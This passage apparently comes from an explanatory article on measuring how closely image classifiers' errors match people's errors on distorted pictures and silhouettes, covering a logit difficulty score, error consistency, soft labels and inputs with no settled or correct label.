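The difficulty score first converts accuracy *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that a change from 98% to 99% counts for more than a change from 50% to 51%. It then subtracts people's average on undistorted pictures from their average on distorted ones, and divides by the standard deviation on the undistorted ones. Suppose people average 95% on undistorted pictures and 80% on noisy ones. The converted values are 2.94 and 1.39. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the noisy pictures score (1.39 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.1.

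The scores fell into four groups, from almost undistorted to unrecognisable. With moderate distortion, convolutional networks' errors were more like people's than vision transformers' errors were. With severe distortion, the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell to nearly zero for blurred and noisy pictures. A single average across the groups would have hidden this reversal. Models trained on images and text did well at both levels of distortion.

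Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. With moderate distortion, people often did, as if something in the picture had misled them in the same way. Some models gave the same wrong answers as people. At very low contrast, people agreed about which pictures were recognisable but rarely about what the others showed, so error consistency alone would overstate their agreement.

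No model in this study agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another. This is consistent with the silhouette results, because Xu and colleagues tested mostly older networks and many more kinds of distortion.

These comparisons cover a narrow part of what a classifier might encounter. People had only a fraction of a second to look and had to choose one of 16 familiar categories. Someone with ten seconds and a free choice of words might answer differently, and nobody has shown that the same models would give similar answers. The full-benchmark tests also leave out the largest chatbots. The silhouette study includes some, but none newer than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and developers have released more capable models since.

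### Inputs on which people have no settled answer

In 11 of Xu and colleagues' 65 conditions, people did no better than guessing, and different people no longer made the same mistakes. They still had to choose a category for each picture, but their answers contain almost no information about the picture, so a classifier could match them only by luck. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving such pictures out of comparisons, because a low score on them would not be evidence about the model.

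People can also disagree when they are not guessing. In the silhouette test, the most accurate of the ten people was right 84% of the time and the least accurate 59%. Error consistency between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, so some pairs' mistakes overlapped much more than others'. A model could predict one person's answers well and another's badly.

Soft labels let a model predict how people's answers would divide, but soft labels for clear photographs don't determine how people would divide over silhouettes, just as ordinary labels for indoor cats don't determine the answer for a cat in a meadow. Someone has to collect answers for the new kind of input, and decide how long people may look and whether they can answer "not clear", because both choices could change the proportion of people who give each answer.

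Even when a clear majority of people agree on what a silhouette shows, they can be wrong. A classifier then can't give both the correct answer and the most common human one, and which is better depends on what the classifier is used for. Claude Sonnet 5 named more silhouettes correctly than Claude Opus 4.6 but gave the most common human answer less often. On this test, Sonnet 5 is the better choice for identifying objects, but a designer who wants to know whether people will recognise an icon would do better with Opus 4.6.

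Some inputs have no correct label. Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of pets receives a picture of a realistic robot cat. Some people would call it a cat and others wouldn't, even though they can all see the picture clearly, because they disagree about what the category includes. The labellers never had to decide whether robots count, so two equally accurate classifiers could give "cat" a probability of 99% and 1%, and neither number would be evidence of what people think. Anyone who needs a consistent answer has to decide what the category should include and then label some pictures of robots.
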